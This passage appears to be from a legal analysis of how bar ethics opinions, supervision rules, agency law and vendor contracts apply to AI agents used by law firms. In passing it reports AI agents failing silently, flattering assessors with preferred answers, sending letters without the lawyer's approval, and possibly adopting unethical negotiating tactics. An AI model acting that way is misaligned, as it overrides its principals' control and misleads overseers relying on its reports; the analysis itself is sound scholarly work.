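California's advice also limits what an agent can do in client intake. A lawyer who follows the part on confidentiality would need human review before the agent sent a caller's information to anyone outside the firm. The agent could ask questions and store the answers unattended, but a person would have to review any email asking the caller's hospital for records before the agent sent it.

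The Alabama State Bar's opinion is more general. The Bar counts agentic AI among the tools that have moved "from novelty to daily utility", and it applies the same duties to solo practitioners and large firms while accepting that their resources differ. It also expects familiarity with AI to become part of basic competence as law schools teach it. Lawyers might then have to explain why they did not use AI, as well as how they supervised it when they did.

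On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Guideline 9D covers the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, and a separate guideline, 9E, covers agentic AI and "systems authorized to act". The association placed both with its guidelines on managing a firm and supervising junior lawyers, not with the earlier one on competence. New York therefore treats an agent mainly as something to supervise, along with paralegals and vendors.

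Florida may adopt the firmest limits. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. In one example from the draft, a lawyer asks an agent to manage a calendar. The agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas, and each task has its own risks. Lawyers would also have to consider telling clients when an agent is recording their conversations, and the draft recommends telling them.

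The Florida Bar's ethics review committee was due to vote on the draft in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves it, Robert expects the bar's board of governors to take a final vote in the spring.

### Which texts bind lawyers

Disciplinary counsel can charge a lawyer with breaking a conduct rule that the state has adopted, but not with ignoring an ethics opinion. Formal Opinion 512, the Alabama, Oregon, Washington and Florida opinions, the New York guidelines and California's guidance are all advice on what the binding rules mean. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), for example, notes that the New York guidelines do not amend the state's conduct rules. Counsel may still use such advice to show what a reasonable lawyer would have done.

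The wording of the advice can make it look more like law than it is. The State Bar of California's 2023 guidance said that lawyers "should" understand the risks of AI, and the revised version says they "must". The State Bar also deleted a sentence telling readers to treat the document as guiding principles, but it did not make the guidance binding.

Courts, by contrast, can make binding rules about the papers they receive. *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026) announces a rule, Part 161, under which lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it but must carefully review the result. A New York lawyer who files an agent's brief without reading it therefore breaks a court rule as well as ignoring the bar's advice.

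Florida's Supreme Court has also made changes affecting competence, confidentiality, candour and the supervision of nonlawyer assistants, in an opinion that Baggé-Hernández (2025) discusses in *AI in the Scales of Justice*. In most states, though, the binding text is still a set of conduct rules written with human helpers in mind.

### Assistant, service provider or tool

The Florida Bar's governors asked the bar's ethics committee whether lawyers had to supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, such as paralegals, according to *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators.

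The Florida Bar's *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers’ use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* cautiously supports the view that lawyers' existing duties cover AI. The committee conceded that Florida's Rule 5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person", but found that many of the standards for such assistants "provide useful guidance" for AI. It reasoned by analogy that lawyers should treat software in much the same way as a nonlawyer assistant, without deciding that software is one.

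The analogy lets lawyers apply existing guidance to practical questions. An older Florida opinion lets nonlawyers interview potential clients if they make clear that they are not lawyers, ask only for facts, and refer legal questions to the lawyer. The committee applied this guidance to intake chatbots. It also took a principle from an opinion about overseas paralegals, who should receive only the information they need for the client's work and none about the firm's other clients. Giving an agent access to every file in the firm would violate that principle.

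The Florida Bar seems to have relaxed the duty to check AI work between its proposed and final opinions. Under the proposal, a lawyer "must always review" the work of generative AI. The final opinion, as quoted in RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for review "in situations similar to those requiring review of the work of nonlawyer assistants". So a lawyer who would not reread a trusted paralegal's routine letter might not have to reread one written by an agent.

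But lawyers trust a paralegal partly because of what they know about that person. New York's version of Rule 5.3, *Lawyer's responsibility for conduct of nonlawyers*, makes the necessary supervision depend on factors such as "the experience of the person whose work is being supervised". A paralegal who has prepared 500 court forms correctly will probably get the next one right. An agent with the same record may behave differently after the vendor changes the underlying model, and the firm may not know about the change. Florida's committee compared the risks of generative AI to those of "inexperienced or overconfident" assistants, whom a sensible lawyer would watch closely.

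According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion applies Rule 5.3 by requiring lawyers to supervise the software vendor, and does not treat the AI agent itself as an assistant. This largely avoids the difficulty with "person", since a vendor is an organisation whose practices a lawyer can investigate. The Oregon State Bar suggests checking a vendor's references, security policies and confidentiality terms. Lawyers should also look into other companies' software that the product relies on, because those companies may receive client information.

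A lawyer can vet a vendor thoroughly and still have little control over what the agent does on a given task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client. The agent creates other agents to gather information, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records. One of them might send the letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the firm could acquire a client nobody there meant to represent, even if it had vetted the vendor carefully.

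The Oregon State Bar addresses this risk by advising lawyers to approve an agent's autonomous actions. It also recommends that the system notify a responsible lawyer whenever a chatbot may have led someone to think they had become a client, and that the lawyer or trained staff promptly review the conversation. The State Bar bases its advice on approval on Rule 5.3 too, so it does not limit the rule to vendors as clearly as NWSidebar's reading suggests. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers may not have a vendor to supervise.

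The Washington State Bar Association also concentrates on people and companies. It says the main parts of the duty to supervise are training the lawyers and staff who use AI and evaluating vendors' promises and safeguards. In one hypothetical case, a senior partner gives everyone at her firm a new AI research tool with only a brief email of instructions. An associate puts the tool's work into a motion without checking it, and the partner glances at the motion before filing it. The association says her failures of supervision include poor training, the lack of a clear policy and an inadequate review of the associate's work. It adds that she delegated her own judgment to the AI.

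California's regulators treat an agent as something the lawyer uses. In a footnote to its guidance, the State Bar's ethics committee says it generally uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense, and that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Its advice under Rule 5.3 is about the people at a firm who use AI. The committee says managers should set policies for them and train them, including on tools that work with little or no human direction.

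| | Florida Opinion 24-1 | Oregon Opinion 2026-208 | California guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest comparison for an AI agent | A paralegal | A service from an outside company | Technology that the lawyer operates |
| Main source of the duty to supervise | Rule 5.3, by analogy | Rule 5.3, applied mainly to the vendor | The duty of competence |
| What disciplinary counsel would examine | Whether the lawyer took the care expected with a paralegal | Whether the lawyer chose and monitored the service with reasonable care | Whether the lawyer's own work was competent |
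| Main difficulty | The rule refers to "a person" | Vetting a vendor gives little control over each action | Managers may not be handling the client's case |

### What depends on the choice

Paragraph (c) of Rule 5.3, which covers misconduct that a lawyer ordered, ratified or knowingly failed to stop, refers to the conduct of a person. Florida's rules on unlicensed practice likewise define a paralegal as a person "qualified by education, training, or work experience" (The Florida Bar, 2026). A court could stretch these words to cover software, but it might hesitate when someone's licence is at stake.

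Paragraph (c) would often be unnecessary because rules on honesty already cover the lawyer. A lawyer who tells an agent to send the other side a false statement has made a false statement, just as if the lawyer had typed it. So has a lawyer who reads an agent's draft, knows it is false and files it.

The gap is more serious for managers. Suppose a firm's AI intake agent is telling callers they have three years to sue when they have two. The managing partner hears about it on Friday and leaves the agent running until Monday. Paragraph (c) could make the partner responsible if a paralegal had been giving the advice, but on its ordinary meaning it does not apply if an AI agent is not a "person".

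Counsel would then need another charge. Incompetent representation would be harder to prove, because the partner may not represent any of the callers. If other lawyers or staff were running the agent, counsel could argue that the partner failed to supervise them or to set proper procedures. That argument would probably succeed if the partner knew of the problem, but it is less direct than a charge under paragraph (c).

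Even if "person" were read broadly, paragraph (c) would be hard to apply to some of an AI agent's errors. It covers conduct that would break the rules if a lawyer did it, and some of those rules depend on what the lawyer knew. That includes a paralegal telling a court something they know is false. When an AI agent invents a precedent, it is much less clear that the agent or any person knew the statement was false.

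The legal route also affects how counsel would judge a lawyer who took some care. Suppose a lawyer investigated an agent's vendor, tested the agent on a sample and restricted its access. While reviewing 40,000 documents for a lawsuit, the agent still gave the other side a confidential letter between the lawyer and the client.

Under Rule 5.3, the question would be whether those efforts were reasonable, and the mistake alone would not be a breach. Under the duty of competence, counsel would look at how the lawyer handled the document review as a whole. Washington's version of that duty requires the "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the work. Neither test requires perfection, and they would probably lead to the same result in this example.

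The duties of supervision and competence are more likely to differ where the lawyer set up good procedures but took no part in the decisions. A lawyer can often satisfy Rule 5.3 by relying on a capable assistant within a well-run system. The State Bar of California expects more personal involvement under the duty of competence. The lawyer must keep control of strategy and use independent judgment to review, verify and correct what the AI produces. Under this standard, letting an agent decide which of a client's three claims to drop would be a problem even if the agent made a sensible choice.

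Under California's Rule 1.1, a lawyer violates the duty of competence only if the failure to perform competently is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. One ordinary careless failure to check an agent would not usually be enough. The "reasonable efforts" standard in Rule 5.3 has no such threshold. California's regulators have written some of the most demanding advice on AI agents, but they base it on a duty that most single mistakes would not violate. Other duties, such as confidentiality or candour to the court, might still apply.

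### Privilege and the lawyer's agent

Courts have faced a similar question about the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. The privilege can extend to someone who helps the lawyer give advice, such as an accountant who explains the client's finances. If AI can help in this way, a court might treat it as the lawyer's agent for this purpose. Two federal rulings from February 2026 touched on this question and leaned toward different answers.

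In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges in New York used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on his own initiative to prepare material about his defence. He later gave the material to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect it, because Claude was not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. But Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent.

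In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman in Michigan was representing herself in a lawsuit against her former employer, and the company wanted records of her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to hand them over. The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, but a person can lose that protection by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti held that the woman had not lost the protection by using ChatGPT, and he described such programs as tools rather than persons.

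Neither judge had to classify an AI agent to which a lawyer had delegated work. Rakoff's remark about agents concerned facts not before him, and Patti called ChatGPT a tool in deciding whether Warner had disclosed anything to anyone. The rulings are compatible, since a court could treat AI as a tool for one purpose and as similar to a lawyer's agent for another. They give a little support to both the Florida and California approaches, but they do not resolve any question of professional discipline.

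According to Robert, Florida's draft opinion on agents says lawyers should warn clients that the prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged.

### California's draft comments and AI agents

In August 2025 the Supreme Court of California directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the official comments on the conduct rules. The court mentioned lawyers' use of agentic AI. In response, the State Bar's ethics committee drafted new comments to six rules and updated the guidance, which the bar's trustees approved in May 2026.

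The guidance has a section on AI agents, but the comments in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) do not mention them. The draft comment to Rule 1.1 defines artificial intelligence and tells lawyers to use professional judgment about its inputs and outputs. Under the draft comment to Rule 5.3, lawyers must instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants in the use of technology such as AI. This covers a paralegal who uses an agent, but the comment does not specify whether an agent can itself be an assistant, or who should supervise an agent that no paralegal is operating.

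An obvious objection is that the committee left agents out of the conduct rules and their comments, which have higher status than the guidance, even though the court had asked about agents. For example, the rule against letting an agent file court documents by itself appears only in the guidance. A lawyer who reads only the conduct rules and comments would not find it.

Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) explain the committee's reasoning in a report to the trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. They say the guidance and comments will remind lawyers of their existing obligations until generative AI raises issues that the rules do not adequately address. They accept that the state may later need to amend the rules themselves. The committee reached this view after watching live demonstrations of AI agents.

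The practical argument for this approach is that a detailed comment about agents might be out of date before it took effect. The State Bar replaced its 2023 guidance within three years, and changing the rules or comments requires public consultation and the Supreme Court's approval. But the committee assumes that the existing rules adequately cover agents, which is doubtful. It had to explain in a footnote that supervising an agent falls under competence, because the rule on supervising assistants did not obviously apply. A one-sentence comment saying that competence includes supervising agents would be unlikely to go out of date.

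The committee still has time to add one. After a first round of public comment ended in May 2026, it revised some of its drafts, but not those on candour or supervision. A second round ended in August, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further round, open until 12 January 2027. If the Supreme Court adopts the committee's proposed comments, they will guide lawyers and judges in reading the rules. Under California's Rule 1.0, however, a comment is not a basis for discipline, so disciplinary counsel would still have to prove that the lawyer broke the rule itself.

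## The view that the model fails when the assistant owes no duties

California's ethics committee assumes that rules written for human helpers can also cover AI agents. Critics reply that those rules have never been the only safeguard, because a paralegal also owes duties, learns from correction, and may be fired or sued after ignoring it. An AI agent owes no duties, so a lawyer who supervises one exactly like a paralegal may protect the client less well.

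Meyers and Adler make the point from inside a large law firm. The profession built its approach to supervision "around people and bounded tools", and in their view an agent is neither. A lawyer can't train an agent's judgment, yet the agent makes choices across a whole workflow, with an autonomy that the Model Rules don't directly address. Meyers and Adler expect agents to free lawyers from routine work, but they are concerned about what meaningful human oversight would consist of.

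The point about training needs a qualification, since developers do train models and a lawyer can rewrite an agent's instructions. But a paralegal who learns why one deadline was wrong will usually apply the lesson to other deadlines, while a lawyer who corrects an agent often can't tell whether the correction will carry over.

Academic critics make a broader argument. Kolt (2026), writing in the Notre Dame Law Review, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has recognised nonhuman persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers for two thousand years, but that they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could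 locate, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the responsible position.

Rajagopalan's worry has less force in a law firm, where a client can nearly always identify a responsible lawyer. But a firm that replaces a paralegal with an agent has one fewer person a court can question.

### What a paralegal's own duties do

A careless paralegal can lose their job and, in some states, face a claim from the client. Gabison and Xian note that such liability can motivate an agent to take care, and they ask whether AI agents or their providers face any. A firm can stop using a bad AI agent, but that prospect does not make the agent check its work more carefully. Gabison and Xian argue that to use incentives at all, the firm would have to understand what "motivates" the agent or assume that it responds as a person would.

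On the other hand, the fear of dismissal mainly guards against boredom, fatigue and corner-cutting, and software's mistakes have other causes. Careful testing may do more to prevent those mistakes than the threat of dismissal does to keep a paralegal alert.

A paralegal can also refuse an improper order, and could be prosecuted for obeying it. This gives the client and the court some protection even against a dishonest lawyer. Developers can build refusals into AI products too. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, mention that ChatGPT's programming already stopped it from responding to prompts "intended to defame or harm someone's reputation". But the developer decides what the product will refuse, and a lawyer who dislikes the decision can look for another product.

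Researchers also understand how to make an agent obey better than how to make it refuse. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have robust ways of making an agent do what its user wants and no more, but have thought less about loyalty and about the other people the agent deals with. In legal work those people include the opposing party, whom a refusal might protect. An agent may also behave improperly without being told to. Murray (2026), in *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, warns that an agent whose only goal is the best outcome for the client could develop unethical negotiating tactics.

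The duty to keep confidences is easier to replace. A firm can block an agent's access to a file, which is more dependable than a paralegal's promise not to talk about it, and can bind the vendor to confidentiality by contract. It is harder to protect information that the agent needs for one purpose but should not use for another. Gabison and Xian observe that a person may recognise that something is too sensitive to pass on, while an AI agent may not do so without clear instructions. For example, an agent that books a medical examination might send the doctor the lawyer's private assessment of the case along with the client's address.

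Under agency law, agents should keep their principals informed, so paralegals should report any mistakes they notice in their own work. If a paralegal reports a wrong date while there is still time to file, the mistake may not harm the client. AI agents are less dependable about reporting their mistakes. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to lawyers, acknowledges that agents can fail silently, sometimes repeatedly before anyone notices.

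ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability*, an article from an association of electronic-evidence specialists, describes firms that set triggers to automatically refer certain problems to a person. A trigger can easily catch a missing date or one that falls on a Sunday, but it will probably miss a wrong date that looks plausible. Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help, since language models tend to give answers that the person assessing them would prefer.

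After a mistake, lawyers can question a paralegal under oath, and prosecutors can charge one who lies. For an agent, the main substitute for testimony is a log. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends that courts rely on a complete, timestamped record of the user's inputs and the agent's outputs, tool use, intermediate reasoning and changes. Murray wants lawyers to be able to watch an agent's steps as it works and reconstruct them afterwards, and regards an agent that allows neither as a black box.

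A good log may be more reliable than a paralegal's memory of an entry made eleven months earlier, but it helps only if the vendor records enough and the firm keeps it. A log may also show what an agent did without showing why, because researchers are still studying how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer.

A firm can also bring a claim against a negligent paralegal. If an AI agent makes the mistake, the firm has only whatever rights it holds against the vendor. This is a small loss, because few firms could have recovered much from a paralegal.

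### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

Replacing a paralegal with an AI agent that owes no duties causes a more serious problem for the client. Vicarious liability holds one party liable for another's wrong, so the client cannot recover under it if nobody committed a wrong.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) requires both a principal and an agent to be persons. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organisation or government body that can hold rights and owe obligations, or any other entity with that capacity. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes comment e on that section: "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", along with animals and inanimate objects.

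DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares a program that makes transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty equipment. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was on a "frolic", meaning a departure from work for the employee's own purposes, but DeMott rejects any comparison between a frolic and a malfunction. On this view, a law firm could not disown an AI agent's email by saying the agent had exceeded its instructions.

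Treating an AI agent as equipment makes its actions the firm's actions, which helps a client who needs to show that the firm did something. It doesn't help a client who needs to show that the firm was careless. If the brakes on a bakery's van fail without warning despite regular servicing, the bakery has caused the crash but has probably not been negligent.

The Restatement does not bind courts, although they often follow it, and the comment describes how things stand "at present". Powell, then a law student, argues that the drafters were thinking of simple automated programs rather than systems that can handle unexpected situations, and that agency law should recognise the latter as persons. Such recognition would make the agent a possible wrongdoer only if the law also gave it a duty of care. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can instead attribute an AI system's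 conduct to people, which would achieve the practical aims of personhood without giving AI any legal status.

Several scholars accept that there is a gap. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook that is not specific to American law, predicts that one will emerge as businesses replace employees with systems that cannot commit a tort. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an organisation could profit from an autonomous system whose nature protects the organisation from vicarious liability. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) is more optimistic and finds that AI has not displaced the traditional doctrines, including vicarious liability. That may be true, but a client who relies on vicarious liability still has to identify a wrong.

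Even writers who apply the law on human helpers to software disagree about which part to use. Gabison and Xian treat the user like an employer, while *Acting with AI* compares the agent to an independent contractor. In one example from that paper, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and a speaking slot at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. Under the paper's test, the user's liability depends on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the agent's methods, and a general request would not be enough. If courts applied that test to law firms, a firm that left its agent to work out the details might be less liable than one that gave precise instructions.

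### The missed deadline with an AI agent

Suppose again that a client has until 1 March to sue, and can prove that a timely lawsuit would have brought in $200,000. This time an AI agent reads the accident report, calculates the deadline and enters it as 1 May. The lawyer had tested the agent on several hundred old cases without finding an error, reviewed a sample of its entries every week, and used a second program to flag unusual dates. None of these checks catches the mistake. The lawyer files in April and the court dismisses the case.

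If a well-supervised paralegal had carelessly entered that date, the firm would owe the client $200,000 even though no lawyer had done anything wrong. When the AI agent enters it, the lawyer has not been careless, and there may be no careless employee either. The client bears the whole loss unless they find another basis for the claim.

| Basis of the client's claim | A paralegal enters the wrong date | An AI agent enters the wrong date |
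|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Succeeds, because the paralegal was negligent | Probably fails, because no person was negligent |
| Careless selection or supervision | Fails if the lawyer took reasonable care | Fails if the lawyer took reasonable care |
| The firm's own duty to the client | Likely to succeed, because the firm's employee did the work carelessly | Depends on whether the court judges the lawyer's care or the work itself |

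The difference matters only for mistakes a careful paralegal would have avoided. If the deadline depended on a new statute that reasonable people could read either way, a paralegal who chose the wrong reading might not have been negligent, and the client could lose in both versions.

A client in this position would also dispute that the lawyer was careful. Missing this deadline destroys the entire claim, and a lawyer can check the date in a few minutes. A court could well decide that no competent lawyer would check only a sample of the agent's work and risk missing such a date, in which case the firm is directly liable and there is no gap in liability.

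The gap is more likely to arise where nobody could check every item, as in the contract review for which Formal Opinion 512 allows sampling. If an agent misses a costly clause in the 6,000th contract, the firm can cite that opinion as evidence of reasonable care. Clients are therefore most exposed on the large, repetitive tasks that firms have the most reason to give to agents.

Courts could help the client by inferring carelessness from the mistake. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts may do so when a system is so complex or opaque that the harm "speaks for itself", which would in effect turn negligence into strict liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar rule for companies that develop AI models. When a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury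 without further evidence of carelessness. A law firm with thorough records of its testing might still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

### The lawyer's own duty to the client

Defenders of the supervision model, including ACEDS, can reply that the firm keeps its own duty to the client whether a person or an AI agent does the work.

Whether this closes the gap depends on what the firm's duty requires. If the firm only has to ensure that its lawyers take reasonable care, the lawyer in the example has done enough and the client bears the loss. But if the firm has to provide work that meets the standard of a competent lawyer, a court would look at the calendar entry itself. A competent lawyer who worked out the deadline carefully would have written 1 March, so the firm would be in breach.

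The remark in *Tegman* about supervised paralegals and the decision in *Pincay* both give some support to judging the work. Neither is conclusive, because *Pincay* was not about damages and both cases involved careless people.

Treating an agent's poor work in the same way would be a fairly small step for a court. The client pays for a lawyer's skill and has no say in whether the firm uses a paralegal or a program to keep its calendar. This reply is the best one for a client whose lawyer supervised carefully, because it requires no wrongdoer other than the firm and no new theory of what software is. But a court would still have to accept that a firm can breach its duty of care even when everyone who works there was careful.

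Firms could remove the doubt themselves. Murray recommends that they attach an AI protocol to the engagement letter that lists the tasks they may delegate to an agent and the points where it must stop for a human decision. In the same document, a firm could promise to pay for an agent's mistakes as it would for a paralegal's.

### Judging the agent by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose a more general solution. Since today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, the law would either ascribe intentions to a program or measure its behaviour against an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that use the program would then be responsible. Replacing a human agent with an AI one should generally not lower the duty of care that anyone owes. Lawyers and others who use AI to do the work of a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first, would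 owe the highest standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal works well where liability depends on intention. The law sometimes asks what a person actually knew or meant because a stricter test would discourage innocent behaviour, such as honest speech. Ayres and Balkin point out that programs have no comparable freedom to protect. Under their proposal, a firm whose agent sent the other side a false statement could not defeat a civil claim merely by arguing that software cannot intend to deceive.

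Professional discipline is a harder case because disciplinary counsel would be threatening a human lawyer's licence on the basis of an intention that nobody had, and the lawyer does have freedoms that deserve protection.

The proposal is less clear about negligence. If a court compared the agent's calendar entry with what a reasonable paralegal would have written, the entry would fail that standard and the client would recover $200,000. But Ayres and Balkin also explain that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people and organisations behind them to reasonable care. Under that test, the careful lawyer in the example was not negligent.

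Their discussion of defamation suggests judging the conduct of the people involved. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and ask instead whether the designers were negligent, and whether a user who published the result had taken reasonable steps to verify it. Applied to the calendar, this approach would leave the client in the same position as ordinary negligence law does.

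Ayres and Balkin also expect that some models will eventually make so few errors that users can reasonably rely on them, though in 2024 they thought such reliance unwarranted. If courts judge only the user's care, a firm will find it easier to show that trusting an agent was reasonable as the agent's record improves. Clients would suffer fewer mistakes but would recover compensation for a smaller share of them.

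Legislation could avoid this result. *Tort Law and AI* proposes a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings, on the principle that victims should not lose rights because a business replaced its existing methods with new technology. Legislators would still have to decide which errors make a firm liable. If they chose a reasonable paralegal as the standard, a firm might have to pay for a strange error that no person would make, even if its agent made far fewer errors overall than a paralegal. If they chose a reasonable AI agent, clients would need expert evidence about how other products perform.

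### Whether a paralegal's duties matter in practice

A more practical reply is that clients hardly ever rely on a paralegal's duties. They sue the firm, and the firm or its insurer pays. Gabison and Xian give this some support when they describe legal enforcement against agents as slow and uncertain, which is why principals often prefer monitoring, pay and reputation.

The reply is convincing when the lawyer supervised badly, because the firm then owes damages for its own fault, whether the helper was a person or a program. But if the lawyer supervised well, the paralegal's breach of a duty of care may be the only reason the firm has to pay. That duty therefore matters to the client even if nobody ever sues the paralegal.

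The reply also depends on the firm being able to pay. ACEDS warns that an agent can repeat one error across many clients' cases before anyone notices, and reports that some malpractice insurers are introducing exclusions or limits for more autonomous uses of AI. Suppose an agent misreads a state's time limit and enters the wrong date for 40 clients, each with a claim worth $200,000. The firm would face $8 million in losses. If its insurance excluded the agent's work, a small firm might be unable to pay most of that, even if every client sued it and won.

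## The view that AI companies should carry part of the liability

Some lawmakers and legal scholars want vendors and model developers to pay for part of the harm that AI agents do. They reason that a small firm that loses 40 clients' claims through an agent's mistake may be unable to compensate them, while the vendor that sold the agent may have enough money to do so. The vendor may also have had a better chance than the firm of preventing the mistake.

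Supporters of this view first point to the companies' control over the agent. The developer trains the model, the vendor decides how the agent will use it, and together they test and update the product. The lawyer sees little more than its inputs and outputs. Clio, which sells practice-management software to law firms, may change a feature without notice under its *North American Terms of Service* (2026), although it promises 30 days' warning of a change that materially reduces what the product can do. Kolt describes a related problem that economists call information asymmetry, in which the party doing a task knows more about it than the party that delegated it. Kolt argues that AI agents need new legal and technical infrastructure, including for liability.

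Liability also affects whether anyone fixes a fault. Suppose an error in a vendor's deadline calculations will cost 20 firms $200,000 each, or $4 million in all. The firms can't repair the product themselves, but the vendor could find and fix the error for $500,000. It would do so if it had to pay the whole loss. If it owed each firm at most $12,000, or $240,000 in all, it would save money by doing nothing.

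The risk of losing customers also gives vendors a reason to fix errors. But customers can leave only over faults they hear about, and a firm that has quietly settled with a client has little reason to publicise its mistake.

### What vendors promise in their contracts

A firm that wants to recover money from a vendor will normally have to rely on their contract. Clio's standard terms show how little that contract may help, as do Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023), LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) and Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026). Harvey sells AI products to law firms, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are long-established legal research companies.

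| Vendor | The usual limit on what it pays | What it says about the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | "the total amount you have paid for the service" in the previous six months | Comes "as is"; the firm must review it |
| Thomson Reuters | "the amount payable in the prior 12 months", even for negligence | The firm is "solely responsible" for its accuracy and review |
| LexisNexis | The firm's direct damages or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | May contain errors; users must verify it |
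| Harvey | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater | May contain errors; is not legal advice |

Harvey's limit is much higher for a small customer, but all four vendors also exclude "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach. A vendor could argue that money a firm owes its own client is a consequential loss, and refuse to pay even the capped amount. Harvey's exclusion includes "other economic loss", which would strengthen that argument.

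Thomson Reuters's cap does not cover fraud or reckless disregard of others' rights, and Harvey's does not cover liability that the law forbids it to limit, such as liability for gross negligence. A vendor that knew its agent was miscalculating deadlines and kept selling it might therefore owe much more than a year's fees.

Contracts can also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues. All four vendors promise to defend customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, but none promises to cover a client's malpractice claim. Under Clio's indemnity for AI, the firm must cover Clio's losses from "outcomes based on AI Services or Outputs". A Thomson Reuters customer must cover the company's losses from claims by anyone who benefits from the service through that customer, and the contract's liability cap does not apply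 to that promise.

If an injured client sued one of these vendors directly and won, the vendor could ask the law firm to reimburse it. The firm might then owe the vendor money that it did not owe the client. Courts in many states read indemnities narrowly when a company uses them to cover its own carelessness, so the vendor might not succeed.

Model developers are even harder for a firm to hold liable. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) state that the company's AI features may use other companies' models, and require customers to follow those companies' usage policies as well. Thomson Reuters' general terms extend its liability cap to its outside suppliers. A firm can therefore be bound by a developer's policies without the developer promising it any compensation.

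ACEDS reports that some large firms negotiate rights to audit the vendor, tools for tracing errors and arrangements for sharing responsibility. A two-lawyer practice that accepts the standard terms online will rarely get any of these.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

The client never signed the vendor's contract, so the contract's liability cap ordinarily does not bind the client. The client could try to sue the vendor for negligence, arguing that the vendor designed or tested the agent carelessly or failed to warn of a known fault.

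The main obstacle is the economic loss rule. Negligence law generally compensates people for injury, property damage, and the financial losses that result from them, but not for financial loss alone. If a faulty battery burned down a law office and destroyed a client's painting, the client could sue the manufacturer. But a client who loses a $200,000 claim because of a wrong calendar entry has suffered only a financial loss.

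The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a version of the rule for maritime law in *East River Steamship* (1986), where faulty turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court limited the companies that had chartered the ships to their contract remedies. States apply the rule differently, but a common justification is that businesses can negotiate over financial risks in advance. That justification fits a law firm that chose its vendor much better than it fits a client who didn't know the vendor existed.

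Lawyers do not have the same protection against claims by their clients. Clients hire lawyers partly to protect their finances, so malpractice law lets them recover purely financial losses. One wrong date can therefore make the lawyer liable for $200,000 and the vendor for nothing, even if the vendor was more careless.

Many states make an exception for businesses that carelessly supply false information for others to rely on. The client could argue that the vendor knew law firms would use the deadlines it supplied to protect clients. The vendor would reply that it gave the information only to the firm, told the firm to check it, and had never heard of the client. Courts often limit this exception to a small group of people the supplier had in mind, so the client's chances would depend heavily on the state.

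### Whether an AI agent is a product

Product liability can be easier for an injured person to prove, because a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible property. In *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent "Robot Lawyers"*, a student note in the Lewis & Clark Law Review, Loy (2022) concludes that legal software and its advice may not qualify as products, since both are intangible. Loy contrasts them with inaccurate paper maps, which a federal appeals court treated as products.

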